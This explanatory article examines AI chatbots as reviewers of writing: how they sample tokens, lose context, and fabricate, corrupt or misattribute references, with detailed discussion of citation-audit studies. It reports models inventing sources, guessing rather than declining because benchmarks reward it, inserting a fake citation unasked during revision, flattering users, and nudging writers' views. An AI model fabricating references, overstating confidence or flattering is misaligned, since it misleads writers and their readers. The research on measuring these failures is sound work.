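# AI Chatbots as Reviewers of Writing: Hallucinated References, Inconsistent Criticism and Memory Limits

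## How a chatbot reads a draft and produces comments

An AI chatbot is a computer program that answers typed messages in ordinary language. The best known are OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Many writers now bring them work they would once have taken to a librarian, a colleague or an editor. *From Crafting Text to Crafting Thought* (Liu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) identifies four main uses in earlier research: finding ideas, producing first drafts and summaries, refining prose, and getting feedback on it.

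A chatbot reviewing a draft may recommend articles that do not exist, criticise an unchanged draft differently from one day to the next, or lose earlier material in a long document or conversation. These well-known failings have a lot to do with how the software produces text.

Every chatbot contains a language model, which generates the words. The rest of the product consists of the chat window, the store of old conversations, the search function, and the rules for what to send to the model and when. These other parts cause some of the behavior that people attribute to "the AI", especially the loss of earlier text.

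### Tokens and probabilities

Before a model processes a draft, software cuts the text into tokens, which may be whole words, pieces of words, punctuation marks or single characters. Cook (2025), in *The difference between tokens and words*, put "Hello world!" through the tokenizer of an older OpenAI model and got three tokens: "Hello", "world" with the space before it, and the exclamation mark. Each token has a number in a fixed list (here 9906, 1917 and 0), and the model calculates with these numbers. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives a rule of thumb of 100 tokens to 75 words for English.

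By OpenAI's rule of thumb, an 8,000-word review essay with 60 references, on whether teenagers sleep and learn better when school starts later, comes to roughly 10,700 tokens. OpenAI estimates four characters per token, while Anthropic's *Glossary* gives about 3.5 for Claude, which would put the same essay at a little over 12,000. Tokenizers also change between versions of a model. Anthropic warned that a text could take up to 1.35 times as many tokens with Claude Opus 4.7 as before, and the programmer Simon Willison noted a rise of about 30% between Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Sonnet 5. A reference list probably uses more tokens per word than prose, because tokenizers break rare surnames and long identifiers into small pieces.

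To write a reply, the model takes all the tokens it has been given and calculates a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one and adds it to the text, and the model repeats the calculation on the longer text. A 600-word list of comments takes about 800 rounds of this. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* illustrates the choice with an unfinished sentence, "Instead of turning left, she turned", which "right", "around" and "back" could all complete. If the model gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the software picks one at random with those odds, a step called sampling. Over many runs, about six replies in ten would use "right" and about one in ten would use "back".

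A setting called temperature makes the draw more or less adventurous. As Real Python, a site of programming tutorials, explains, the software divides each token's raw score by the temperature before it turns the scores into probabilities. With z for the score and T for the temperature, the probability of token i is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

If the probabilities above are for T = 1, then at T = 0.5 the probability of "right" rises to 0.78 and that of "back" falls to 0.02, while at T = 2 they are 0.47 and 0.19. As T approaches zero, the model picks the most likely token every time.

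Each token drawn affects all the later ones. A reply about the school essay might begin "The main weakness of this draft is its". If the next token is "structure", the rest of the reply has to continue a complaint about structure. If it is "evidence", the reply discusses the sources instead. The writer can therefore get a different list of things to fix for the same essay.

*Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) reports that two small, older models, given the same prompts repeatedly at a temperature of 0.7, produced a new text on almost every run. Two texts can make the same point in different words, so this result is little help in judging whether the substance changes. Liu, Jin and colleagues came closer to measuring that in *Do AI chatbots find what experts would?* (2026). They asked three chatbots each of their medical questions four times in identical words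 and compared the studies cited in the replies, counting only those that a published expert review had also included. Of the studies cited in at least one of two replies, the share cited in both averaged 80% for ChatGPT, 61% for Claude and 56% for Gemini. All three chatbots could search the web, so some of the difference between replies may come from the search results rather than from sampling.

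Setting the temperature to zero does not quite remove the variation between replies. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces what remains mainly to how busy the server is. A server handles many people's requests in one batch, and the size of the batch can change the order in which it adds up long lists of numbers. Computers round as they add, so a different order can give a slightly different total. When two tokens have nearly equal scores, that difference is enough to change which one is chosen, and the replies differ from that point on. The laboratory ran one prompt 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different replies, according to *GYROval* (2026), a paper on testing models for cultural values. Some newer models no longer allow a temperature of zero. Anthropic's programming interface rejects any value except 1.0 on models newer than Claude Opus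 4.6.

### What the model has in front of it

The model behind a chatbot keeps nothing from one turn to the next (a turn is one message from the user together with the reply). OpenAI's developer guide describes each request as "independent and stateless". The conversation feels continuous because the product sends the earlier messages again with every new one. In an example from Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a user's greeting comes to 12 tokens of input. When the user then asks a question, the program sends the greeting, the reply and the question together, 30 tokens in all. Programmers can also write the earlier replies themselves, and the model continues from them in the same way. A comment that the chatbot made ten minutes ago reaches the model as text, with no record of why it made the comment.

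Both companies can now store the conversation on their own servers, so a program only has to send the new message. This saves the programmer some trouble, but the model still has to process the whole conversation, and OpenAI charges for all the earlier tokens every turn.

The context window is the maximum number of tokens that a model can take into account at once. This limit covers the conversation so far, any attached documents, the product's own instructions, the hidden reasoning that many models write before they answer, and the new reply. Anthropic's *Context windows* lists a limit of 1 million tokens for its recent models and 200,000 for the others.

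The school essay fits easily. If the writer pastes it in with a 100-token request and gets 800 tokens of comments, the total is 11,600 tokens. Follow-up questions of the same size add only 900 tokens each, but pasting in the whole revised essay every time adds 11,600 per round. A 200,000-token window has room for 17 such rounds and a million-token window for 86, or fewer once hidden reasoning uses some of the space. After 17 rounds, the window holds 17 versions of the essay, 16 of them out of date. When space runs out, some chat products drop the oldest text first, and others replace it with a summary (compaction). Some also carry notes about the user from one conversation into the next (saved memory).

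A chatbot's comments draw on its training as well as the pasted draft. During training, a company adjusts the model's weights, a very large set of numbers, until the model predicts the next token well across an enormous body of text. According to OpenAI, the weights hold patterns and not copies of the texts. A model can therefore give a reasonably accurate description of a famous sleep study without a copy of it in the conversation, but the same process can produce a fluent, wrong description of an obscure one. Training also stops at some date. Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the models that Liu and colleagues asked medical questions, came out in February 2026 with training knowledge that ended in January 2025.

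The third source is a search tool, which lets the model look up web pages or papers before it answers. The model writes a query, and the chatbot runs it and adds the results to the context window, where the model can use them as it uses the draft. The reply may still draw on training, however. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, asked three models, all with search switched on, for the bibliographic details of 931 papers. Accuracy was 27.7 percentage points lower for recent papers than for famous ones, and they conclude that the models rely heavily on training even when they can search. Search engines also take time to list new papers, which may explain part of the gap, as a check they ran on their AI papers suggests.

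One paragraph of feedback can combine material from the conversation, the chatbot's training and a web search. A remark that the essay's third section repeats its second comes from the conversation. A remark that sleep researchers usually separate sleep length from sleep quality probably comes from training. News of a trial that appeared last month has to come from a search, unless the chatbot made it up. All three read equally smoothly, and the writer cannot tell them apart unless there is a link.

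### What a writer asks for

People mean different things by "feedback". Some want to know what else the essay should cite. The chatbot's answer may contain bad references, or good ones that leave out the most important work in the field.

Others want a verdict, such as a mark out of ten or a yes or no on whether the essay is ready to submit. A verdict is unreliable if it changes when the user submits the same request twice. It can also be reliable but wrong. A chatbot that gave every essay eight out of ten would be completely reliable, but its marks would have no validity because they would not measure quality.

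A list of faults is easier to check. If the chatbot lists "sleep debt" as undefined, the writer can look at page two and find the definition. But faults that the chatbot leaves out are harder to notice, because nothing on the screen shows that they are missing.

A chatbot's suggested changes can make a sentence smoother but alter its meaning. "Later starts may improve attendance" can easily become "later starts improve attendance", which claims more than the essay's evidence allows. Liu and colleagues, in their work on writing support, cite research showing that AI suggestions can shift a writer's position on a controversial subject and pull prose towards dominant cultural norms, often without the writer noticing. Long stretches of generated text also tend to weaken the writer's sense of owning the work. They draw a comparison with university writing centres in the United States, which began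 around the 1940s by cleaning up students' papers and moved, some forty years later, towards helping students revise for themselves.

They based a prototype, Writor, on that model. It discusses a draft but does not supply wording to copy. Thirty writing instructors, tutors and AI researchers reviewed it and judged its style of feedback as good as or better than that of commercial chatbots, though without the depth of a human teacher. Their opinions do not show whether students write better with it. The distinction between commenting and rewriting is still useful, because a bad comment, unlike a bad rewrite, changes the essay only if the writer acts on it.

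### Three kinds of bad reference

References can fail in three ways, and each needs a different check. The examples here are invented. Suppose the library holds one real article, "Later Bells, Longer Nights" by Osei and Harland, published in *Sleep and Schooling* in 2017. It followed 400 pupils at two schools in one city and found that they slept 25 minutes longer on school nights after the first lesson started later. It did not examine their marks.

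A **hallucinated reference** points to a work that does not exist. For example, a chatbot might cite "Harland and Whitcombe (2019), 'Later Bells and Examination Results', *Sleep and Schooling*". Suppose the journal and one of the surnames are real, but nobody wrote the article. *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (2026) describes this pattern from a manual inspection of fabricated and untraceable references. They had believable surnames from the right field in new combinations, titles that nearly paraphrased real ones, well-known journals and conferences, and sometimes a DOI (the permanent code that publishers give an article) that had the right format but led nowhere. Each part looks right by itself, as one would expect from a process that picks likely tokens one after another, but a likely surname followed by a likely title need not match an actual publication.

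A **corrupted reference** points to a real work but gets a detail wrong. For example, "Osei and Harland (2015), 'Later Bells, Longer Nights', *Journal of Adolescent Rest*" gives the wrong year and journal. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026), which rechecked the references in survey papers about AI, found 41 real works with a faulty identifier, and 30 of those identifiers led to a different work. Another reference credited a *Nature* feature by two journalists to "Jo, A.", apparently a mangled form of the illustrator's name. That error probably came from automatically harvested catalogue data, so a corrupted reference does not prove that a chatbot wrote it.

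An **unsupported citation** correctly identifies a real work but cites it for a claim that isn't in it. If the essay states that later starts raise exam marks and cites Osei and Harland (2017), a catalogue search will find the article, but the study did not measure marks. *How Are Citations Wrong?* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) sorts these errors into nine categories. "Pupils slept 45 minutes longer" would be a numeric error. "Teenagers everywhere sleep longer" over-generalises from two schools, and "pupils slept longer and got better marks" has evidence for only its first half. The categories are sometimes hard to tell apart. When two researchers independently labelled small samples, their agreement was 0.76 for one part of the data and 0.63 for the other, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The problem predates chatbots, and the same paper cites a systematic review of the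 medical literature that put errors of this sort at 25.4%.

Researchers define "hallucination" differently. *CiteAudit* (2026), a test set for citation checkers, includes wrong years, wrong venues and bad identifiers, while the study of medical questions separates such errors from references that match no publication. The chatbot's 2015 version of Osei and Harland is therefore a hallucination under *CiteAudit*'s definition but a clerical error about a real article under the medical study's. Published hallucination rates are comparable only if the studies counted the same kinds of mistake.

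## References written from the model's memory

A chatbot without a search tool cannot look up references. When a writer asks for sources, the model generates the references as it generates all its text, one token at a time, using probabilities learned in training.

### How a model composes a reference

Suppose the writer of the school essay asks for a study showing that later starts raise exam marks. The model processed a huge number of reference lists in training, so the most likely tokens will form something that looks like a reference, with a surname, year, title and journal.

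The surname comes first. Names that often appeared near phrases such as "school start times" in the training text get high probabilities, and the software might draw "Harland". A year follows, probably from the period when the subject was popular. The title then has to fit the topic, the surname, the year and the request for exam marks. If "Later Bells, Longer Nights" were a classic that thousands of papers cite, "Nights" would be almost certain to follow "Later Bells, Longer", and the model would reproduce the real title. If the training text mentioned the article only once or twice, many words would be about equally likely after "Later Bells", and the software could just as well produce "Later Bells and Examination Results". The journal is easier to get right, because a field has few journals and their names appear often. The software never compares the finished reference with a list of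 works that exist.

Chatbots attach made-up titles to real authors because training text repeats names far more often than titles. An active researcher's name appears in hundreds of papers and reference lists, usually near the same few subjects. A title is a long string of words that belongs to one work, and the model has to get all of it right. If a reference is 40 tokens long and the model has a 99.9% chance of getting each token right, the whole reference will be correct 96% of the time. At 99% per token the figure is 67%, and at 95% it is 13%. This calculation treats tokens as independent, but the second half of a title is easier once the first half is right, so the figures only illustrate how quickly small error rates compound.

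In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked three chatbots, none of which searched the web, for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. ChatGPT answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning", DeepSeek gave a title about algebraic methods, and Llama gave one about learning and playing games. All three titles were plausible for a computer scientist with Kalai's interests, but none was correct, and all three chatbots also gave the wrong year.

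In a much larger test, *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed one reference from each of 69 passages from medical papers and asked 26 models without web search to supply it. Of 24,518 replies, 55.4% named a paper that the researchers could not find in any of four indexes. Another 30.9% named a real paper and gave an identifier that led to it. In these replies, the journal was right 97.1% of the time and the year 95.8%, but the author list only 51.7%. When the list was wrong, the model had typically given the correct first author and invented the others. This is likely because most texts cite a paper in the form "Osei et al.", which names only the first author.

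Models also get identifiers wrong, because they can't work out a paper's number from its subject. One model gave the exact title of a heart study with the PubMed number of an orthodontics paper. *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, a 2026 audit of published papers, found that false references disproportionately credited scholars who were already prominent, which fits the same explanation.

Asking a model again about a reference sometimes shows whether it learned the title firmly in training or made it up. *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?* (Agrawal, 2023) reports that models including GPT-4 often gave inconsistent author lists when asked repeatedly about a hallucinated reference, and often recalled a real reference's authors correctly. The model therefore has at least some of the information needed to mark a reference as doubtful, even though its reply doesn't show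 it.

### Why models guess

A model could avoid these errors by replying "I don't know." Kalai and colleagues argue that models so often answer anyway because of the first stage of training and the way developers test the trained model.

The first reason is that some facts follow no pattern. A model can't work out a person's birthday from their name or job, so the date has to have appeared in its training text. An old statistical method, the Good–Turing estimate, uses the share of things seen only once to estimate how much has not been seen at all. If a birdwatcher notes down 100 birds and 20 of them are the only one of their species on the list, there is roughly a 20% chance that the next bird will belong to a new species. By the same logic, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect a base model (one trained only to predict text) to get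 at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

They derive this from a more general result:

err ≥ 2 · err_IIV − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the share of the model's statements that are false. The term err_IIV is the share of mistakes in a hypothetical test called "Is it valid?", in which half of the statements are true and half are false. The test sorts them using the model's own probabilities, counting any statement above a set probability as true. |V|/|E| is the number of true statements divided by the number of false ones, which is 1/364 for one person's birthday. The last term, δ, measures how far the model's probabilities stray from those of the training text, and it is usually small after the first stage of training. If a model cannot tell true birthdays from false ones at all, it gets half of the test wrong, and the formula gives an error rate close to 100%. Producing a true statement is harder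 than recognising one because there are many more ways to be wrong.

When an article is mentioned only once, on one web page, nobody could guess its exact title, year and page range from its subject, just as nobody could guess a stranger's birthday. A researcher's field does narrow down the title, though, which may be why the false titles are so believable.

This argument does not predict how often a finished chatbot will invent a reference. It gives a minimum error rate only for base models, and Kalai and colleagues point out that a model which always answers "I don't know" makes no errors. *Innovation* (2026), a later theoretical paper, adds that the framework behind the birthday result has no independent notion of truth and counts as a "fact" any statement that the source of the training text could produce. For a model trained on Wikipedia, a true statement absent from Wikipedia would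 count as a hallucination.

The second reason is about incentives, and a little arithmetic is enough to see it. Most tests of language models award one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model's best guess has probability p of being right, guessing earns on average

p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

while declining earns 0. A guess with a 1% chance is still worth making. Imagine two models that can each answer 60 questions out of 100. The first declines the other 40 and scores 60. The second guesses, gets 4 of the 40 right, and scores 64, with 36 false answers along the way. It ranks higher in the published table, and a developer who trains models to do well in such tables will get more models like it.

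Now suppose a wrong answer loses c points. Guessing then earns p − c(1 − p) on average, which is positive only if p is greater than c/(1 + c). With a one-point penalty, a model should answer only if it is more likely right than wrong, and the guesser in the example would drop from 64 to 28. With a three-point penalty, a model should answer only if it is at least 75% sure. Kalai and colleagues want the main tests to change their scoring in this way, because a few special tests for hallucination cannot outweigh all the others.

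In results from Topaz and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8 refused to supply a reference in 52.1% of its replies and fabricated one in 10.2%, leaving 37.7% that named a real paper. Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost always answered, fabricating a reference in 13.0% of its replies and naming a real paper with a working identifier in 76.6%. If each real paper earns one point and fabrications carry no penalty, Opus 4.8 scores about 38 out of 100 and Sonnet 4.5 at least 77. Opus 4.8 would score higher only if each fabricated reference lost more than about 14 points.

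So a scoring rule alone would not make this cautious model look good. Its refusals did not reliably prevent false references, as 21.3% of the references it supplied were fabricated. (The comparison between models is rough because they did not all receive the same mix of passages.) Still, someone who would rather have no reference than a false one may set the penalty at 14 or higher, because a single fabricated source can badly damage an essay.

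### The first measurements

Most later work starts from *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT* (2023). William Walters and Esther Wilder had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each write short literature reviews on 42 topics from many fields, then looked up all 636 references. GPT-3.5 had fabricated 55% of its references and GPT-4 18%. Of the references to real works, 43% from GPT-3.5 and 24% from GPT-4 contained substantive errors, such as a wrong volume or page number. The fabricated references always combined a real journal with an article that did not exist, according to the summary in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026). Hyperlinks accompanied 18% of the fabricated references and 5% of the real ones, so an unchecked link is not evidence that a reference is real.

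If rare facts are the problem, models should do worse on subjects with a smaller literature. *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication* (Linardon, Jarman and colleagues, 2025) tested this with GPT-4o on three psychiatric conditions. GPT-4o fabricated 6% of its references on major depression, and 28 to 29% on binge eating disorder and body dysmorphic disorder, which the public knows less about and researchers have studied less. Among the real references, 36.2% of the DOIs were wrong. The study covered only three conditions, but the gap is wide and in the expected direction.

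### Naser's audit of ten models

*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (Naser, 2026) is a much broader study. M.Z. Naser, a structural engineer at Clemson University, asked ten models without search about 101 topics and collected 69,557 citations. The topics came from structural engineering, climate and environmental science, biomedicine, and language technology and AI. Most of the models were small or mid-sized, and Naser deliberately left out the largest ones of the time, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus.

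A program searched three databases for each citation and scored the best match out of 100, with 60 points for the words of the title and 20 each for authors and year. Citations scoring 80 or more counted as real, and the rest as hallucinated. Hallucination rates ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Naser also published the rates for a threshold of 65, and they are very different.

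| Model | Counted as hallucinated, threshold 80 | Counted as hallucinated, threshold 65 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 11.4% | 9.3% |
| GPT-5-nano | 23.3% | 17.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 28.9% | 14.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 33.5% | 11.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 45.3% | 16.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 47.2% | 23.8% |
| Mistral Small 3 | 48.3% | 18.1% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 48.8% | 19.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 49.4% | 18.0% |
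| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.8% | 22.8% |

A real article can score between 65 and 80 when the model shortens its title. Suppose the database lists the invented sleep study as "Later Bells, Longer Nights: Evidence from Two Schools" and the model leaves out the subtitle. Four of the eight words match, so the reference gets 30 of the 60 points for the title. With full marks for authors and year, the total is 70, and a usable reference counts as a hallucination.

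Naser checked the scoring by having GPT-4.1-mini search the web for 75 citations from each score band. It judged all 75 of those above 80 to be real, 71 of those between 65 and 79, and 8 of those below 65. Most of the citations counted as hallucinated, 16,939 out of 29,028, were in the middle band, where nearly all of those checked were real. Applying each band's own figure leaves about 900 non-existent works in the middle band and 10,800 in the lowest, or 17% of all citations. The reported rate of 41.7% is about two and a half times as high. Applying the lowest band's figure to both bands would give about 37%, because it would treat most of the middle band as fabricated.

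Even the 17% is an estimate from small samples. It also leaves out corrupted references, because a web search can find a real paper despite a mangled title or a wrong year. *Citing Less Critically* (2026) made a similar check on other models and suggests that the correction should be larger for stronger models. Of 100 titles from GPT-5.1 that its program could not match, 21 were exact titles of real works, compared with 3 of 100 from the much weaker Claude 3.5 Haiku.

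Naser found a higher rate when the prompt asked for recent work (74.1%) than when it asked for the most important and influential papers (55.0%). All ten models showed this gap, which ranged from 12 to 24 percentage points. Both figures are above the overall rate of 41.7%, so the overall rate cannot be an average of these two alone.

The explanation is in the appendix. Only some of the prompts asked models to recall papers from memory, and only those came in a "recent" and a "seminal" version. Other prompts supplied a list of papers and asked for the best five. Choosing from a list gives a model little opportunity to invent anything, yet these choices count in the overall rate and in the rate for every model. If they were all real and the two versions of the recall prompt yielded equal numbers of citations, about 65% of the total came from memory. That is close to what the prompts would lead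 one to expect, as the recall prompts asked for at least eight papers and the others for five. (The test statistic that Naser gives for the gap would fit a smaller group, of about 23,000 citations, so the exact split is uncertain.)

The strict threshold makes the models look less accurate than they are, while the supplied lists make them look more accurate. With both problems corrected, roughly a quarter of the references that these models recalled from memory did not exist.

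The recency gap is believable, though its exact size is not, because a paper from last year has had little time to collect mentions and one published after training ended has none in the training data. The differences between subjects fit this explanation. Rates were lowest for language technology and AI, at 26.6%, and highest for structural engineering, at 50.1%, where more of the literature is in subscription journals. The real papers that the models cited had a median of about 360 to 1,130 citations, depending on the model, compared with 50 to 100 for a typical paper in these fields. The real papers a writer gets from a model's memory will therefore mostly be ones that are already well known in the field.

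In the two families where Naser could compare sizes, GPT-5 and Llama 4, the larger model had the lower rate at both thresholds. GPT-5-mini did much better than the older GPT-4o-mini, but Claude Haiku 4.5 did worse than the older Haiku 3.5 at both thresholds. Naser suggests several possible reasons for Haiku's decline, including changes in the training data, but cannot choose between them. The prompt may also have contributed, because it told models to "only cite papers you are confident exist" and, in the next sentence, to list at least eight. A model that was confident of only five papers could not follow both instructions. The two GPT-5 models gave less than half as many citations as most of the others, and had the lowest rates.

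Naser sorted the "hallucinated" citations by how closely they resembled real works, and concluded that models mostly distort real references and seldom invent new ones. Only 6% of these citations resembled nothing in the databases. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because more than half of the citations were probably real, and an invented title on a heavily studied subject will share words with some real title by chance.

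### Asking several times

The audit's most useful finding for a writer may be that a title is more likely to be real if more than one model produces it. Database searches confirmed 16.5% of titles produced by only one model, 87.4% of those produced by two, and 95.6% of those produced by three or more. The pattern was similar when a single model received the same prompt three times, with 28.6% of titles confirmed if they appeared in one run and 88.9% if they appeared in at least two. This makes sense because a well-known title has a high probability in every run, while an invented one depends on a series of random draws that are unlikely to repeat.

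The size of the benefit is doubtful, however. Naser does not describe removing the papers chosen from supplied lists, and models that read the same list will naturally agree on real papers. The strict threshold also makes the low figure for unrepeated titles less reliable, since a real title with a word missing looks like a different work that only one model named.

*Higher Reasoning Effort Improves Reference Verifiability and Changes Reasoning Summaries in GPT-5.5* (Mobini, Algaba and Ginis, 2026) provides a cleaner comparison with a stronger model. GPT-5.5 received the title, authors and abstract of each of 1,000 papers and was asked to list 20 relevant references from memory, once after reasoning briefly and once after reasoning at length. About 37% of the references from the first run appeared again in the second. The paper's totals imply that the databases confirmed about 89% of these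 repeated references and about 72% of those that did not recur. Repeated references were still more likely to be confirmed, but the difference was far smaller than in Naser's audit.

Keeping only the repeated references would also have discarded more than half of the real ones. About one in nine of the references kept would still have needed a search, which takes less than a minute and is a better way to check whether a reference is real.

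Naser also trained a program to spot false references from their wording alone. Given one real and one "hallucinated" reference, it rated the "hallucinated" one as more suspicious 83% of the time, even for models not used in its training. False references listed fewer authors and used "et al." in 5% of cases, compared with 22% of real ones. But more than half of the references labeled as hallucinated in the training data were mislabeled, so the program may partly have learned to spot incomplete references.

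### References that nobody asked for

Naser concludes that requests for citations cause models to hallucinate references, making the problem "prompt-induced rather than intrinsic". The evidence is that the models produced no references in 3,030 replies to prompts that did not ask for any. However, the appendix shows that these prompts instructed the model, "Do NOT cite specific papers, authors, or references", and that the user's message repeated the instruction. The result therefore shows that models can follow such an instruction. Testing whether they cite references unasked would require leaving it out.

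Maxim Topaz, who led the study of 26 models and teaches at Columbia University, had an experience that goes against Naser's conclusion. Topaz told a Chinese business newspaper about using a chatbot to polish a commentary for a journal (Lin, 2026, *Is AI Causing a Research Crisis in Biomedicine?*). Topaz knew about hallucinations and checked the citations, and the text went through several rounds of revision. The journal's editor then questioned one of the references. The chatbot had added a work that did not exist, and Topaz's checks had missed it. The experience led Topaz to start looking for false references in published papers.

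One anecdote is enough to disprove a claim that models never add references unasked, but not to establish how often they do. Topaz also did not say which chatbot it was or how the request was worded. The behavior makes sense, because scholarly commentaries are full of sentences that end in a citation, so a model rewriting one is likely to produce another citation. Naser's plain explanations of a topic had no such pattern to continue.

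Asking a chatbot to improve a text's style can therefore change its sources, so checking the references before a revision isn't enough. Comparing the reference lists from before and after each revision would catch an addition like the one in Topaz's commentary. Instructing the chatbot not to add or alter citations should also help, judging by how consistently Naser's ten models followed their instructions.

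### Models from 2026

Models have improved a good deal since Walters and Wilder's study. Mobini and colleagues confirmed 78.3% of GPT-5.5's references in databases when the model reasoned briefly and 84.8% when it reasoned at length. A further 9.35% and 8.45%, respectively, were possible matches. The remaining 12.4% and 6.8% had no good match, though some of those may be real works that the search missed. Longer reasoning helped in every field, by 1.8 to 12 percentage points.

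GPT-5.5's summaries of its reasoning were a poor guide to the accuracy of its reference lists. The summaries mentioned doubts and checks more often when the model reasoned at length, but at either setting, the lists with the most cautious summaries were no more accurate than the rest. The model had no search tool, so it could only "check" a reference by generating more text about it. The extra reasoning still improved the lists somewhat, though the study does not show how. Mobini and colleagues raise the possibility that the model shifted towards better-known papers.

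Topaz and colleagues got worse results from models of the same period. Across the five models released in 2026, 35.3% of replies were fabricated. GPT-5.5 named a real paper with a working identifier in 75.8% of its replies and got every detail right in 48.1%. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest share of fully correct replies, at 54.6%.

The tasks explain part of the difference. Mobini and colleagues let the model choose any 20 works on a subject, so it could stick to famous ones. Topaz and colleagues asked for one reference to fit a particular sentence, and 50 of their 69 passages had been published with a fabricated reference, so some may have had no suitable paper to cite. Writers make both kinds of request, and asking for a citation for a particular sentence is riskier than asking what to read about a subject such as school start times.

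The newest models seem to do even better. Owen Queen of Stanford University and a colleague tested 20 models, the latest from the end of 2026, with the original prompts from earlier research on 50 well-known weaknesses of language models. Gubailovsky (2026), in *AI Models No Longer Invent References but Flatter More and More*, reports for the Russian magazine TechInsider that the newest models hardly ever cited works that don't exist.

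*NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) tested models on Thai law by giving them the facts of real court cases and recording which sections they cited from memory. One of Claude Fable 5.2's 4,940 citations was to a section that does not exist, as was one of Gemini 4 Argon's 3,692. Weaker models with freely available weights accounted for most of the false citations.

It is easier to cite a real section of a law than a real article, though. Sections are numbered consecutively, so a wrong number will often match another real section, and the citation can still pass a check that the section exists. A wrong title usually matches no article. The Thai counts therefore show that the best models rarely cite sections that don't exist, but they don't show how often a reference from memory is the right one for the sentence.

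## Literature reviews written with search tools

A chatbot with a search tool can copy references from pages it has just found, which is much easier than composing them from memory. When Topaz and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.8 without a search tool, it fabricated about a fifth of the references it supplied. In another experiment, it used search to write five long reports and fabricated no references.

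A review can still go wrong at every step. The chatbot turns the request into search queries, receives lists of results, opens some of them, takes notes, writes prose from the notes and attaches citations. A poor query or a poor choice among the results leaves out important works. Misreading a source or attaching it to the wrong sentence produces unsupported citations. Most corrupted references arise at the end, when the model writes out the bibliographic details. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all offer a "deep research" mode that repeats this cycle many times and then produces a long report. Developers call a model that chooses its own next step an agent.

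### From the question to a list of papers

If the writer of the school essay asks for a review of research on later start times, the chatbot may not search at all. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) sent the same 1,000 user prompts to four models with optional web search. GPT-5.3 searched for 140 prompts and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 825. It is therefore worth asking explicitly for a search.

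If the chatbot does search, the wording of the query makes a large difference to the results. Li and Zhao (2026), in *Where Scientific Search Agents Fail*, gave an agent 540 questions, each describing one paper to identify. In one condition the agent had to paste the whole question into the search engine, and in another it wrote short keyword queries. Keywords brought the right paper into the search results for 88% of the questions, compared with 38% for the pasted question, but the final answers improved much less.

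| What happened to the right paper | Whole question as query | Short keyword queries |
|---|---|---|
| The agent named it | 96 | 133 |
| It never appeared in the results | 333 | 64 |
| It appeared, but the agent never opened it and answered wrongly | 67 | 277 |
| The agent opened it and still answered wrongly | 44 | 66 |

When the agent searched by keyword, it usually failed because it did not open a paper that was already in its search results. Even when the right paper first appeared among the top five results, the agent left it unopened 47% of the time. Li and Zhao then added a rule that made the agent open a paper after each search before it could search again or answer. The agent tried to read papers 27% more often, but the number of questions on which it reached the right one rose only from 191 to 199, and its accuracy did not change. The test collection had the full text of every target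 paper, so an ordinary search could well be harder.

*Inspire* (2026) tested agents on 476 research problems in computer science. The agents were better at finding a single useful earlier paper than at putting together the broad selection that a literature review needs.

The order of search results can also bias a review's conclusion. In *Search Shapes Conclusions*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) had two small, older models search fixed collections of medical studies on 200 questions. Each study had a score from −1 to +1 showing which answer it supported and how strongly. The researchers changed only whether the supporting or opposing studies came first. The average score of the studies the models opened differed by 0.24 between the two orders. A review based on either selection could describe every study accurately and still be one-sided. If the first results on school start times all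 report better attendance, a chatbot may search for similar studies and stop before it reaches a trial that found no change in marks.

Chatbots also use different search engines. In conversations donated by 613 people, Amani and colleagues found that ChatGPT's searches returned an average of 43 links per request and Claude's 17. Reddit and YouTube dominated the results for ChatGPT and Grok but were absent from Claude's. The chatbots cited between 2% (Grok) and 34% (DeepSeek) of the links they received, and tended to choose more popular websites. Most of the requests were everyday ones, so the figures are weak evidence about scholarly searches, but it makes sense for a writer who wants journal articles to ask for them.

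### Nineteen known papers

Researchers need a list of the studies a search should find before they can count the ones it misses. In *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature*, Romanov, Bax and Niederer (2026) used as their list the 19 studies behind the main table of a 2006 review of how strongly calcium binds to a protein in heart muscle. Seven research agents each ran five times with the same instructions to find up to 20 original studies published before 2005.

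Claude Opus 4.8 did best, finding 54% of the 19 papers on average, though individual runs found between 7 and 14. Gemini 3.1 Pro found between 1 and 7 papers. GPT-5.5 was much steadier, finding 7 or 8 papers per run, or about 39%. Edison, an agent built for literature searches, found about 30%.

If research on school start times also had 19 essential studies, a writer who ran Opus 4.8 once would miss between 5 and 12 of them, and one who ran Gemini once would miss between 12 and 18. Two students could send identical requests and one could get twice as many of the essential studies as the other, but neither report would show what was missing. GPT-5.5 is consistent, but it may leave out the same 11 or 12 papers every time. A longer report isn't necessarily more complete. Edison's reports averaged 10,000 words, about twice as long as those from Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, but contained fewer of the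 papers.

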